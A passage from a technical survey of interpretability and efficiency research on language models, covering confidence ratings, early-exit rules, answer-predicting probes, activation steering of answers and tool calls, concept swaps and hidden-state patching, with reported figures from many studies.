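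The researchers then strengthened 20 internal features linked to uncertainty. This corrected 32 of 34 errors in the sentences and 30 of 82 errors where the model should have said "I don't know", but only one of 241 errors in the numerical ratings. The model can apparently represent uncertainty that its numerical rating doesn't reflect.

One reason may be that the network also adjusts the rating as it produces it. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied cases where two models with about 3 billion parameters were more confident in their own wrong answer than in the correct answer substituted for it. They traced much of the excess confidence to a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, that act at the token where the model produces its rating. Removing the most important connections between these components eliminated 74–79% of the models'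 preference for high numbers over low ones. A high rating can come from this late adjustment as well as from a favourable stored assessment.

It is less clear whether to ask for the answer and the confidence rating together. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for one direction in the hidden states that represents accuracy and another that represents stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two directions were weakly aligned when the model only rated its confidence, with a cosine of up to 0.26. They were opposed when the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, with a cosine as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar therefore recommend asking for the answer and the rating in separate requests.

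However, the cosine depends on how researchers find the directions. Miao and Ungar used the weights of trained probes instead of differences between averages and got values below 0.04. They interpret this as evidence that the model represents accuracy and confidence separately. But two probes can have nearly perpendicular weights and still make similar predictions if the features they use tend to occur together. Anyone relying on stated confidence should compare both ways of asking on questions with known answers, using the exact wording and rating scale they plan to use.

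## Stopping early when the answer is settled

After a model's answer is settled, the model still runs its remaining layers and generates the rest of its reasoning. Early exit means skipping some of that work. A layer exit takes the next token from a middle layer and skips the layers above it. A reasoning exit ends the visible reasoning and takes the answer immediately. A model may make hundreds of layer exits in one reply but only one reasoning exit, so mistakes have different consequences in the two cases.

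### The threshold rule for layers

A layer exit needs a lens, or something like it, to turn the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. If p_l(k) is the probability of token k after layer l, the confidence at that layer is

c_l = max over k of p_l(k)

The model outputs its top token at the first layer where c_l reaches a threshold λ. If no layer reaches it, all the layers run as usual.

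Schuster, Fisch and colleagues applied this idea to each generated token in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022). Their threshold becomes less strict as the text grows, presumably because an early mistake can affect everything after it. They set it so that the quality of the whole output stays within a limit the user chooses. *Two-dimensional early exit optimisation of LLM inference* (Hůla, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2026) puts the speed-up at up to three times.

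To choose λ, researchers run the full model on sample text and compare its tokens with those from the middle layer. Xie, Li and Kang (2026), in *FlexEE*, use the lowest threshold at which a target share τ of the early tokens match:

λ_l = min { λ : (exits that match the final layer) / (all exits) ≥ τ }

Suppose a layer's confidence in its predictions for four tokens is 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and only the last prediction differs from the full model's. If the required match rate τ is 0.9, the threshold is 0.7, because lowering it to 0.6 would reduce the match rate to 75%.

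The right threshold depends on the kind of text. Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, read Qwen2.5-1.5B at layer 14 of 28 and required 90% of the tokens from early exits to be among those the full model might plausibly produce. This took a threshold of 0.30 for arithmetic word problems and 0.98 for explanations in Chinese. At those thresholds, the model could exit early on 96% of the arithmetic tokens but only 8% of the Chinese ones. Developers who don't know what users will ask have to use 0.98 for everything, which cuts early exits on arithmetic to 50%.

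Measuring confidence also takes computation, because the model has to score its whole vocabulary. Kaplan calculated that one such check takes as much computation as 9.2 layers in a 24-layer model with 0.5 billion parameters, and 2.4 layers in a 28-layer model with 7 billion. Xie and colleagues reduce this computation by scoring the full vocabulary at one layer only. They keep the top 30 tokens (80 for Llama 3) and consider only those at later layers. The model exits when the top token's probability and its lead over the second most likely token are both high enough. This made Llama 2 7B up to 1.27 times as fast, or 3.16 times when half of its weights had to come from slower memory.

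But early exit raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.32 to between 6.10 and 6.42, even in versions of Llama trained to make their middle layers readable. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about a text. A value of 5 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

### What a skipped layer leaves missing

At every layer, attention uses vectors called keys and values, which the same layer computed for earlier tokens. The software stores them in a key-value cache. If a token exits at layer 14 of 28, the upper 14 layers compute no keys or values for it, so these will be missing from the cache when a later token runs through those layers.

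There are several ways to deal with the gap:

- **Copying.** The system passes the hidden state from the exit layer directly through the key and value matrices of the upper layers. Kaplan used this method. The results are approximate, and the system still has to load weights from the layers it skipped.
- **Recomputing.** *EE-LLM* (2023) adds the tokens that exited early to the next forward pass and computes the missing entries properly, which gives back some of the saving.
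- **Restricting exits.** If no token may exit later than the one before it, no token needs a missing entry. But a difficult token then can't use more layers than the easy token before it. *River-LLM* (2026) discusses this cost and proposes an exit that produces the missing entries itself.
- **Waiting.** Xie and colleagues keep the hidden state of the token that exited, then process it together with the next token once that token reaches the skipped layers.

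None of this matters if the fast answer is a single token, such as "yes" or an option letter, and the reply ends there.

### Why the full model has to remain available

Even if a middle layer is usually right, taking every token from it without the confidence check can produce incoherent text. Kaplan tried this with layer 12 of the 24-layer model, and the output typically stayed coherent for only about eight tokens. The text's perplexity under the unmodified model was 178, compared with 1.70 for text written with all the layers.

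If 70% of early tokens are acceptable and errors are independent, only about 6% of eight-token stretches contain no bad token (0.7⁸). Errors also compound, because each bad token becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one. Kaplan trained the readout on the full model's text, so it becomes less reliable as the output drifts from that text. Retraining the readout on the faulty output reduced perplexity to 16.0, but the text stayed coherent for only nine tokens.

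A fallback limits the drift by running the remaining layers whenever confidence is low. At half the full cost, this gave a perplexity of 3.2, compared with 14.4 when the full network ran at fixed intervals regardless of confidence. Even so, a fallback did not preserve correct answers. Kaplan gave three models 60 arithmetic problems, with exits allowed about halfway through the network:

| Model | Right, full model | Right, threshold 0.7 | Right, threshold 0.85 |
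|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60 | 10 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 12 | 34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 | 28 | 40 |

The usual measure of quality did not reveal this failure. With the 0.7 threshold, 87.4% of the 7-billion-parameter model's early tokens on arithmetic were acceptable, the highest rate among the seven kinds of text. Perhaps five of the about 200 tokens in a reply carry the answer, so getting all five wrong lowers the token score by only 2.5 percentage points. Tests of layer exits should therefore grade final answers as well as compare tokens.

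Having the full model check a draft avoids the problem. In speculative decoding, a small model or the full model's early layers draft several tokens. The full model checks them in one pass, keeps those before the first one it rejects, and replaces that one with its own. With strict checking, the output has the same quality as the full model's. Every token still goes through every layer, but several go through together, which saves time when loading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic. Hůla and colleagues cite speed-ups of 1.82 to 2.16 times for LayerSkip, which drafts with the model's early layers.

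### Why calibration is not enough

Exit rules compare a network's confidence with a threshold. In *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026) argue that better calibration is the wrong target for improving exits. Suppose no layer can classify an image correctly. A well-calibrated exit gives it low confidence, so the network runs all its layers and still gets it wrong.

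They instead define the ideal decision at exit m, where yₘ is that exit's answer and y is the correct one:

stop at m if yₘ = y, or if no later exit would give y

They trained a small network at each exit to predict this decision from the exits' confidence scores. One image classifier, limited to a quarter of its full computation, had an accuracy of 71.4% originally, 71.9% after calibration and 73.3% with the new scores. The expected calibration error was 0.21, 0.02 and 0.15 respectively, so the most accurate version was not the best calibrated. Making the same classifier overconfident also gave better results than calibrating it.

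The experiments used only image classifiers, which give a single label. In generated text, a wrong token also damages what follows, so giving up early may do more harm. The new score can't be used to judge whether an answer is trustworthy, because it is high for hopeless cases as well as for correct ones. A system that refers doubtful answers to a person still needs a separate estimate of correctness.

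### Limiting the damage from bad context

Skipping a model's later layers can improve its answer. When a prompt contains misleading examples, accuracy may peak in the middle layers and fall in the later ones. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a busy nurse who labels a non-urgent case as urgent in the examples for a model that summarises patient notes.

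Their system uses the threshold rule but allows exits only in the second half of the layers, because the early layers are often confident and wrong. If no layer is confident enough, the system discards the context and answers from the question alone. They choose the threshold by measuring how much harm the context does:

harm = error with context and early exit − error without context

For a question with one right answer, harm is 1 if the context turns a right answer into a wrong one, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 otherwise. A statistical test on sample questions selects a threshold that keeps average harm below a chosen limit. A limit of 0.05 allows a net loss of up to five right answers per 100 questions.

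Earlier methods counted negative harm as zero, so helpful context could not offset harmful context. Wynn and colleagues kept the negative values by rescaling the measure to run from 0 to 1. With a harm limit of 0.05, their method used 53% fewer layers on average across eight classification tasks and stayed within the limit.

Wynn and colleagues also tested T5-Large, an older model, on questions about short passages. The system discarded 3.0% of the misleading passages and 0.9% of the helpful ones. When it discarded a misleading passage, the answer without the passage was better than the early-exit answer 71% of the time. The guarantee covers average harm on questions like those in the sample, but it doesn't protect against a particular malicious prompt. They also warn that their rule may work less well for long replies.

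### When more reasoning is worth having

For a reasoning exit, the question is whether the answer available now is as good as the one the model would eventually give. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) separates the two chances involved:

gain from continuing = P(right at the end) − P(right if stopped now)

A probe trained to predict whether the finished answer will be right is not enough to decide when to stop, because it doesn't measure how likely the model is to be right if stopped now. Suppose two pieces of unfinished reasoning each have an 80% chance of ending in the right answer, but if stopped now, one would be right 90% of the time and the other 30%. An accurate probe would give 80% for both, even though stopping would raise accuracy in the first case and lower it sharply in the second.

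The longest reasoning runs are mostly on hard problems, so a fall in accuracy at long reasoning lengths doesn't prove that reasoning does harm.

### Stopping with a probe

Boppana and colleagues used an attention probe, which combines the hidden states of all the tokens so far, to predict the model's final answer. The procedure has four steps:

1. Let the model reason as usual, and read its hidden states at the chosen layer.
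2. At regular points, such as the end of each paragraph, use the probe to get a probability for each answer option.
3. If the highest probability is at least 95%, stop the model and return that option.
4. If the reasoning ends first, use the answer the model writes.

If the probe is well calibrated, the option it returns differs from the model's eventual answer at most 5% of the time. The exits should then cost no more than five percentage points of accuracy. The results fit this limit:

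| Model | Questions | Tokens saved | Accuracy, as a share of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | MMLU-Redux | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | GPQA-Diamond | 26.1% | 98.2% |

These figures come from Boppana and colleagues' web page for the study. Their conference abstract instead gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, the figures quoted in the background section, without stating a threshold. In the paper, they report a third result for GPQA-Diamond. With the threshold lowered to 80%, the saving was 50% at 97% of the original performance.

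DeepSeek-R1's apparent improvement on GPQA-Diamond amounts to about one question, since the test set had only 157. The probe also predicts the model's answer, which may change with further reasoning. In the Python example described earlier, the probe's confidence in the wrong answer reached 90% before the model corrected its mistake, so stopping at a 90% threshold would probably have produced the wrong answer.

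A probe for four options can't handle open-ended answers, so Scalena and colleagues trained attention probes to recognise whether the model has no clear answer yet, a temporary guess or its final answer. When the probe detects a final answer, the model stops reasoning and writes it. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, this shortened reasoning by a median of 35% for GPT-OSS-20B, 48% for Qwen3-14B and 55% for Gemma 4 26B. The probe signalled a final answer before the answer had settled in 6%, 2% and 16% of runs, respectively. This rate reached 21% on other sets of questions, so the probe needs testing on the questions it will be used on.

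### Why repeated answers are a poor signal

A user who can't read a model's hidden states can force an answer at intervals during its reasoning and stop it once several answers in a row agree. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) tested 3,520 versions of this rule in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, using recorded reasoning from two models on three sets of maths problems. No version met their preset standards for both accuracy and savings.

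Nearly all of 1,500 MATH500 runs of a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 reached a point where three forced answers in a row agreed. The first answer to repeat this way was right in 50.5% of these runs, while the final answer was right in 90.7%. On one problem, the model gave the same wrong answer, 37, ten times in a row and later reached the correct answer, 46.

Requiring more matching answers before stopping helped but reduced the savings. With 12 required, the rule saved 32% of the tokens, but 10.6% of its stops (216) returned an answer that the model would have abandoned if it had continued. In 155 of these, the model would have corrected a wrong answer. In only 16, stopping preserved a right answer that the model would have lost.

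Early forced answers also depend on the wording of the request. Two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning, compared with 16% in the final third. Much of the agreement among early answers may therefore come from repeating the same request before the model has settled on an answer.

Confidence worked better than agreement as a signal for stopping. A method called DEER waits for natural breaks in the reasoning, has the model write a trial answer, and stops if the model gives that answer a high probability. At a saving of 28%, accuracy fell by 0.5 percentage points with DEER and by 6.0 with the best agreement rule. Mo and colleagues tested agreement only on its own, so it may still be useful combined with other signals.

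Training can also teach a model when to stop. *Settle* (2026) reports 40.4% fewer tokens than a method that adjusts the end-of-reasoning token. Accuracy was 0.84 percentage points higher, but the 95% interval (−0.08 to 1.82) includes zero, so the two methods did not clearly differ in accuracy.

### Skipping the reasoning altogether

A system can also decide before any reasoning whether a question needs it. Sarfati and colleagues did this for EF-32B, the forecasting model, by measuring how widely its forced answers were spread. They took the eight most probable answers, rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, and calculated the entropy:

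H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

H is 0 if one answer has all the probability. It is 0.33 for two answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.69 if they are equally likely. The researchers divided the 302 test questions into thirds by entropy:

| Spread of forced answers | Right without reasoning | Right with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 54% | 56% |
| Medium | 35% | 39% |
| High | 9% | 13% |

They suggest answering immediately when the spread is low, reasoning when it is medium, and searching for more evidence when it is high. Searching is plausible in the high group because only 5% of its prompts contained the correct answer, compared with 16% in the low group. But they did not test the search step, and reasoning added four points in the high group, as much as in the medium group. Each group had about 100 questions, so these small differences are uncertain.

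A simple trained classifier used the entropy, the top answer's probability, its lead over the second answer and the number of different answers to decide whether to answer immediately. It saved 30–47% of the tokens across the test sets, with accuracy within about one percentage point of full reasoning. It also did better than a rule based on stated confidence, which reflects a question's difficulty more than whether reasoning would help. But reasoning hardly improved this model's accuracy on the main test set, so skipping it could not have lowered accuracy much there. The same classifier might reduce accuracy more on problems where the written steps matter.

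In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) make the same decision with a linear probe on the last token of the prompt. The probe predicts the answer that Llama 3.1 8B would give after writing an explanation. They use validation questions to find the lowest confidence threshold at which at least 90% of the probe's predictions match the model's answers. The system then returns the probe's prediction if the probe's confidence reaches that threshold. Otherwise, the model writes its explanation. If no threshold meets the 90% target, the model always writes an explanation.

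Across 27 classification datasets, this cut computation by 65% on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4%, with accuracy rising on several datasets. The probe tended to differ from the model on questions the model would have got wrong anyway, so those mismatches did less harm. When Ashok and May trained and calibrated the probe on other datasets for the same kind of task, the average reduction rose to 81%, but accuracy fell by 2.3% on average. The probes did worse when the model's replies were longer. These tasks, such as judging sentiment or choosing among options, are also better suited to early answers than long calculations are.

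### What a lost answer costs

Suppose a company asks a model 1,000 questions, each reply takes 2,000 tokens, and 900 answers are right. If early exit works as well as it did for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, the totals change as follows:

| | Full reasoning | Exit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 2,000,000 | 646,000 |
| Right answers | 900 | about 870 |

The exits save 1,354,000 tokens and lose about 30 right answers, or one for every 45,600 tokens saved. Early exit is worthwhile only if

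cost of a lost answer < (tokens saved × price per token) / right answers lost

At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the company saves $13.54, or about 46 cents per lost answer. That may be acceptable for sorting product reviews. If a person paid $20 an hour has to spend five minutes correcting each mistake, a lost answer costs about $1.67, so full reasoning is cheaper.

The same calculation can compare stopping rules. With the maths results from Mo and colleagues, a 28% saving would be 560,000 tokens. DEER would lose five right answers, so it would pay off if each were worth less than $1.12. The best agreement rule would lose 60, so each would have to be worth less than about 9 cents.

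On GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek-R1 showed no loss, so the formula sets no limit. But a test of 157 questions could easily miss a 2% loss. In the example, a 2% loss would mean 18 fewer right answers for 668,000 saved tokens, and the limit would be about 37 cents. A small test is enough to measure the savings, but showing that the loss is small enough takes many more questions.

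## Changing the answer by editing hidden states

A researcher who can read a fast answer may also want to change it, either to test whether the model relies on it or to correct a mistake. The methods in this section edit hidden states while the model runs, without changing its weights. They need the same access to the model as a probe does.

### How to steer a model

A steering experiment has six steps:

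1. Compute the direction w = μ_yes − μ_no, as for a difference-of-means probe.
2. Choose the layer to edit. The one where the probe works best is a common choice.
3. Choose the token positions: the prompt, every token the model writes, or both.
4. Choose a strength α. A positive value pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no".
5. Run new questions with and without the edit, and count how many answers change.
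6. Repeat the test with an equally long vector that points in an unrelated direction.

At every chosen position, the hidden state h becomes h + αw. The same α can change the state much more in one model than in another, because the lengths of w and h differ between models. If h has length 100 and w has length 5, an α of 4 moves the state by a fifth of its length, and an α of 12 moves it by three fifths.

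To build the control, take a random vector r, remove the part that points along w, and stretch the rest to the length of w:

r′ = r − ((r · w) / (w · w)) · w

control = r′ · ‖w‖ / ‖r′‖

With w = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), r′ is (0.64, −0.48) and the control is (4, −3), which has the same length as w and is perpendicular to it.

### What a flip shows about cause

If the edit changes answers in the predicted direction and the control does not, something along w influences the answer. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) tested this with questions that a model could answer from either of two documents. Without steering, a Qwen model used the second document in 51.5% of 200 test cases. Steering towards that document raised the share to 74.7% of the cases with a clear choice; 41 answers changed in the intended direction and one changed in the other. Steering the opposite way lowered the share to 32.2%, and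 35 answers changed as intended and one changed in reverse. With a random direction as the control, the share stayed between 51.0% and 52.3%.

An edit that flips the answer does not show that the model normally makes the choice this way. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports that a large steering vector changed the behaviour of Qwen and Llama models, but an edit the size of the natural difference between two runs did not, and neither did inserting the hidden state from the other run at one layer. The large vector may therefore push the network into a state that it never reaches by itself. The Qwen model also responded to vectors of the same size in several other meaningful directions, so a random vector can be too weak a control.

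How to interpret the result also depends on which positions are edited. If the edit continues while the model writes its final answer, it may make the word "yes" more likely at that point without changing any earlier decision.

### Flipping yes-or-no answers

Cox and colleagues steered five small models on their four tasks with two possible answers. They edited the hidden state at every token after the prompt, at the layer where the probe had worked best, and raised the steering strength from 0 to 20 in steps of 2. They steered only questions that the model had answered correctly, so every flip turned a right answer into a wrong one.

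Steering flipped more answers than the random control edits in every case, but the control edits also flipped many. Their flip rate generally levelled off at around 50%, the rate expected from random guessing between two options. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Their probe directions were no more effective than those of the smaller models, but random edits flipped fewer of their answers. The comparison may slightly understate the effect of steering, because the control questions included some that the model had originally got wrong, and those answers may be less stable.

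Stronger edits also left more replies without a readable answer, so Cox and colleagues stopped most of the tests before the strength reached 20. Anyone who reports a flip rate should also report the share of replies without a readable answer, because a rate based on only a few readable answers can mislead.

In the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B, steering flipped few answers, barely more than the control did, even for anachronisms, where a probe could predict the answer well before the reasoning. Cox and colleagues suggest that this model's answers depend more on its written steps. Another possible reason is that GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components. Esakkiraja and colleagues left GPT-OSS out of their steering experiments because they thought it needed a different technique.

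### How the text follows a flipped answer

To see what happens to the reasoning when steering flips an answer, Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge the replies. It decided whether the reasoning contained a false statement, and whether the conclusion would follow if all the statements were true. The two judgements give four categories:

| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
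| All statements true | Sound reasoning | Non-entailment |
| At least one statement false | Confabulation | Hallucination |

The claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, mentioned in the background section, is a confabulation. Without steering, the model stated a true premise and answered correctly. When steered towards "yes" with a strength of 8, it made up the basketball claim, which supported the new answer. In another question, the golfer Mel finished above Ada. The steered model changed this to "Ada finished above Mel" and concluded that Ada came first.

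In cases of non-entailment, the model states true facts but gives an answer that contradicts them. In one question about a fruit stand, the steered model was told that limes were the cheapest fruit and asked whether that was plausible. It repeated that limes were the cheapest, then answered that the statement was implausible.

A reader can detect non-entailment from the reply alone, but must know the facts or reread the question to detect a confabulation.

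Cox and colleagues argue that confabulations are evidence that steering doesn't merely damage the model, because choosing a false fact that supports the answer requires working reasoning. They also argue that in non-entailments, the edit affects the answer without going through the text. Their counts weaken the first argument. In a random sample of 200 classified replies with flipped answers, 47 were confabulations, 40 were non-entailments and 108, more than half, were hallucinations, which contain both a false statement and a conclusion that doesn't follow. The judge labelled the other five sound, which must be a mistake. However, the sample mixed weak and strong edits, and hallucinations became more common as the strength rose. The judge also changed its label for 18.5% of the replies when it classified them again.

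The second argument has a gap, which Cox and colleagues point out. Their edit was still active when the model wrote its answer, so a non-entailment could also come from the edit directly affecting the final word. Ending the edit just before the answer would separate the two explanations, but they left this test to future work.

### Adding and removing a tool call

Esakkiraja and colleagues steered reasoning models' decisions about whether to call a tool. They built a steering vector from hidden states just before the first token of reasoning and added it both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote. Injecting means pushing the model towards a tool call it would not otherwise make, and suppressing means pushing it away from one it would. They tested 100 new examples for each combination of model, benchmark and direction. The table shows how many decisions flipped at the highest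 steering strength. The second benchmark, BFCL, combines requests that the listed tools can fulfil with requests that they cannot.

| Model | Benchmark | Flipped by suppressing | Flipped by injecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

In most cases the flip rate rose steadily with the strength of the edit. The exception was suppression in GLM-Z1-9B on When2Call, where the rate stayed between 9% and 11%.

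As a control, Esakkiraja and colleagues edited hidden states along a direction that separates true from false statements in a logic task. This flipped no decisions in any model or benchmark. The result is cleaner than the control in the yes/no experiments, but they tested only one unrelated direction. They also say they applied the control during generation, while the tool-call edit covered the prompt as well, so the two edits may not have matched exactly.

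Reasoning did not protect the model from the edit. At the highest strength, Qwen3-4B flipped in 18–29% of cases with its thinking mode off, and more often with it on in every comparison. One explanation is that the edit acts on every token of the reasoning, so the model first writes text that favours the tool call and then treats that text as a reason to make it.

Steered models often wrote more. When injection flipped Qwen3-4B's decision on When2Call, the average length of its reasoning grew from 420 tokens to 735. When the model kept its decision, the length stayed at about 157 tokens. Under suppression, however, the replies that kept the tool call grew most proportionally, from 208 tokens to 477. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't indicate whether steering succeeded.

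When asked to "play baby Shark" without steering, Qwen3-4B wrote that its only tool, a volume control, could not play music. With steering, it noted the same mismatch but added that the user might want the volume control, and it set the volume to 100. In the example about finding a salon in Pleasanton, the model under suppression wrote that the city's name might need a state after it. It produced almost three times as much reasoning as it did without suppression, then asked for more details instead of calling the tool.

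GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each steered reply with the original and put the change into one of six categories. Across the steered models and benchmarks, they agreed on the category for 161 decisions that injection had flipped. In 108 of these, the steered model invented facts, settings or wishes of the user. In another 48, it mentioned an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds. These two categories make up 97% of the 161 flips, which supports the conclusion that the steered models rationalise the new decision and seldom resist it.

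Invented support was less common under suppression, appearing in only four of the 88 flips on which the judges agreed. In 61, the model hedged at length or wavered between the two actions, and in the other 23 it argued fluently for the new one. The task may cause part of this difference, since calling an unsuitable tool requires some invention and declining to call one does not. The judges also knew which reply had been steered and in which direction, which may have affected their labels.

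Some models recover from an edit. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines 146 replies in which steering pushed a model off topic and the model corrected itself partway through. Internal features linked to self-correction were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic text as in ordinary correct replies. The correction reduced the effect of steering but did not remove it. Recovery may occur in these cases because drifting off topic is easier to recognise from the text than a wrong yes/no answer.

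### Swapping one concept for another

Steering adds a new concept without removing the old one. The lens-based swaps in Claude exchange two concepts and leave the rest of the hidden state alone. If V contains the Jacobian lens's vectors for "spider" and "ant" side by side, the researchers first find the two amounts c that best describe h in terms of these vectors. They then exchange the two amounts, which gives σ(c), and write the result back:

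h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Suppose the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "ant" is (0, 1, 0), and the hidden state is (5, 1, 7). The hidden state contains 5 times the spider vector and 1 times the ant vector, so swapping these amounts produces (1, 5, 7). The third number, which stands for everything else the model has stored, does not change.

The researchers make this edit at every token position and across a range of layers. In the spider example, the edit changed the answer from "8" to "6". The model still had to work out how many legs an ant has, so the edit affects the information that later layers use, not just the word they produce. On 50 questions of this kind, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the answer that matched the edit 70% of the time, as did Sonnet 4.5.

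One swap can also change several answers. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, the language and the continent that the model named. In the Claude study's larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, swaps produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. Most failures occurred where the original concept had appeared only weakly in the lens. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words, so they may be least useful for correcting arithmetic mistakes.

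The lens directions make up a small part of what the model stores about a concept, but they have most of the effect on these answers. The researchers built another representation of the unspoken step in 90 two-step questions and split it into a part that the lens vectors could express and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for 10–15% of the variation. Swapping it gave the intended answer in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. When the researchers held the lens part fixed while swapping the remainder, the success rate fell from 28% to 6%.

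A swap can change what a model reports without changing what it does, as with the Spanish passage in the background section. Exchanging numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the line length the model stated for one passage from 46 to 65, but the model still broke its own lines in the same place.

### Moving states from written reasoning into a direct answer

The edits described so far require the researcher to pick the new answer or concept. Patching can avoid this by copying a hidden state from a run in which the model reasons into one in which it has to answer directly. If the model then answers correctly, the state carried useful information.

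Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tried this on 1,319 school maths problems from GSM8K. They let the model reason and stored the hidden state of every token it wrote. Then they asked the same question again, told the model to give only the final number, and replaced the hidden state at the last token of the prompt with one of the stored states from the same layer. The model then continued without further edits.

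Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7% of the problems without reasoning and 84.6% with reasoning. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one patch led to the right answer, but some patches could succeed by luck, because a piece of reasoning with 170 tokens has well over 2,000 combinations of token and layer to try. To test this, the researchers took about 65,000 successful patches and replaced the inserted states with random vectors of the same length. Of these, 20.7% still led to the right answer, so the content of the inserted states accounts for most, but not all, of the effect.

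Some hidden states that led the model to the right answer came from reasoning that had gone wrong. In one problem, a plane flies 1,200 miles in three hours, and the question is how many more hours it would take to fly another 2,000 miles. The written reasoning reached five hours and then wrongly subtracted the first three. After a patch from an early token of that reasoning, the model answered five. Llama's reasoning ended in a wrong answer on 211 problems, and for 205 of them at least one patch gave the right one. Successful patches were rarer in these problems, though, at 12.6% on average.

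Many patches may have worked by making the model reason again despite the instruction to answer directly, since the inserted state often did not contain a finished answer. This would also explain how some random vectors could succeed. Patches from the first quarter of the reasoning worked more often (33.6%) than patches from the last quarter (22.0%), although the model had usually calculated little by then. Llama was right 62.5% of the time when a patch led it to write out full reasoning, compared with 10.8% when it gave only a number. When the model had enough room to write, patching from the best single position and layer in the first quarter solved up to 80% of the problems, close to the accuracy of normal reasoning.

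In their later study, Mehrafarin and Konstas extended the method to 25 tasks, most with fixed answer options. On average, 17% of the states led Llama 3.1 8B to the right answer, and 28% led Qwen 2.5 7B to it. Without a patch, the two models answered 46% and 52% of the questions correctly, so patching in a randomly chosen state usually lowered accuracy. The patched runs did better than the ordinary direct runs only on GSM8K and another arithmetic task.

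### Directions that depend on the right answer

Mehrafarin and Konstas also used their results to build a separate direction for every question. They averaged the states whose patch had given the right answer (c⁺) and those whose patch had failed (c⁻), and combined the two:

d = c⁺ − 0.5 · c⁻

Before the direct run wrote anything, they turned its last hidden state z to point along d, keeping its length:

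z′ = ‖z‖ · d / ‖d‖

This one edit raised average accuracy from 46% to 85% in Llama and from 52% to 86% in Qwen, with the models writing only about 19 tokens per question. Ordinary written reasoning reached 69% and 77%. But sorting the states into successes and failures requires knowing the correct answer. In 22 of the 25 tasks, the model chooses from a few options, so a direction built from states that produced "True" may just make the model output "True". When evaluating logical expressions, both models scored 100% and wrote two or three tokens.

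The three tasks with numerical answers are better evidence that a direction can start a useful computation, because the models wrote out short steps on those tasks. On GSM8K, Llama reached 86% accuracy with 39 tokens, compared with 85% and 179 tokens for ordinary reasoning. However, the direction was derived from the same question that the model was answering, along with its written reasoning and correct answer.

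The gain disappeared when Mehrafarin and Konstas removed this information. A single direction averaged over all the questions in a task left accuracy at 46% in Llama and 50% in Qwen, even on the questions used to compute the average. Training a model to predict the right direction from the direct prompt did not improve accuracy either. The result shows that one well-chosen edit can be enough to produce the right answer, but it does not provide a way to find that edit when the answer is unknown.

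### Whether editing can correct mistakes

To correct an answer by steering, you have to know which direction to steer. On a yes/no question, anyone who knows that the answer is wrong also knows the right one and can replace it without editing the hidden states.

A correctness probe could choose which answers to flip, but it has to be accurate. Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 85 right. A probe flags 20 answers as doubtful, and nine of those are wrong. Flipping all 20 corrects nine answers and spoils 11. If steering succeeds equally often on right and wrong answers,

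net gain = flip rate × (wrong answers flagged − right answers flagged)

so it helps only when more than half of the flagged answers are wrong. Tests of correction should count both kinds of change. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) does this for number puzzles, at the end of the solution and also partway through, where it records whether steering makes a solution reachable or puts it out of reach.

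A direction that stood for "correct" in general would avoid the need to know the answer. Attempts to use one have mostly failed, even where a probe can detect the errors:

- *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found at best modest gains from steering along an error direction. Mixing states from wrong and correct reasoning in equal parts reduced the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model to zero.
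- On medical questions, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) could identify cases where long reasoning led to avoidable mistakes with 71.6% accuracy, but fixed steering vectors did not correct them. The same method did change how often a model refused requests, so a programming error is an unlikely explanation.
- *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) steered along a direction that separates runs in which an error carries through to the answer from other runs. The error rate stayed flat at every strength.

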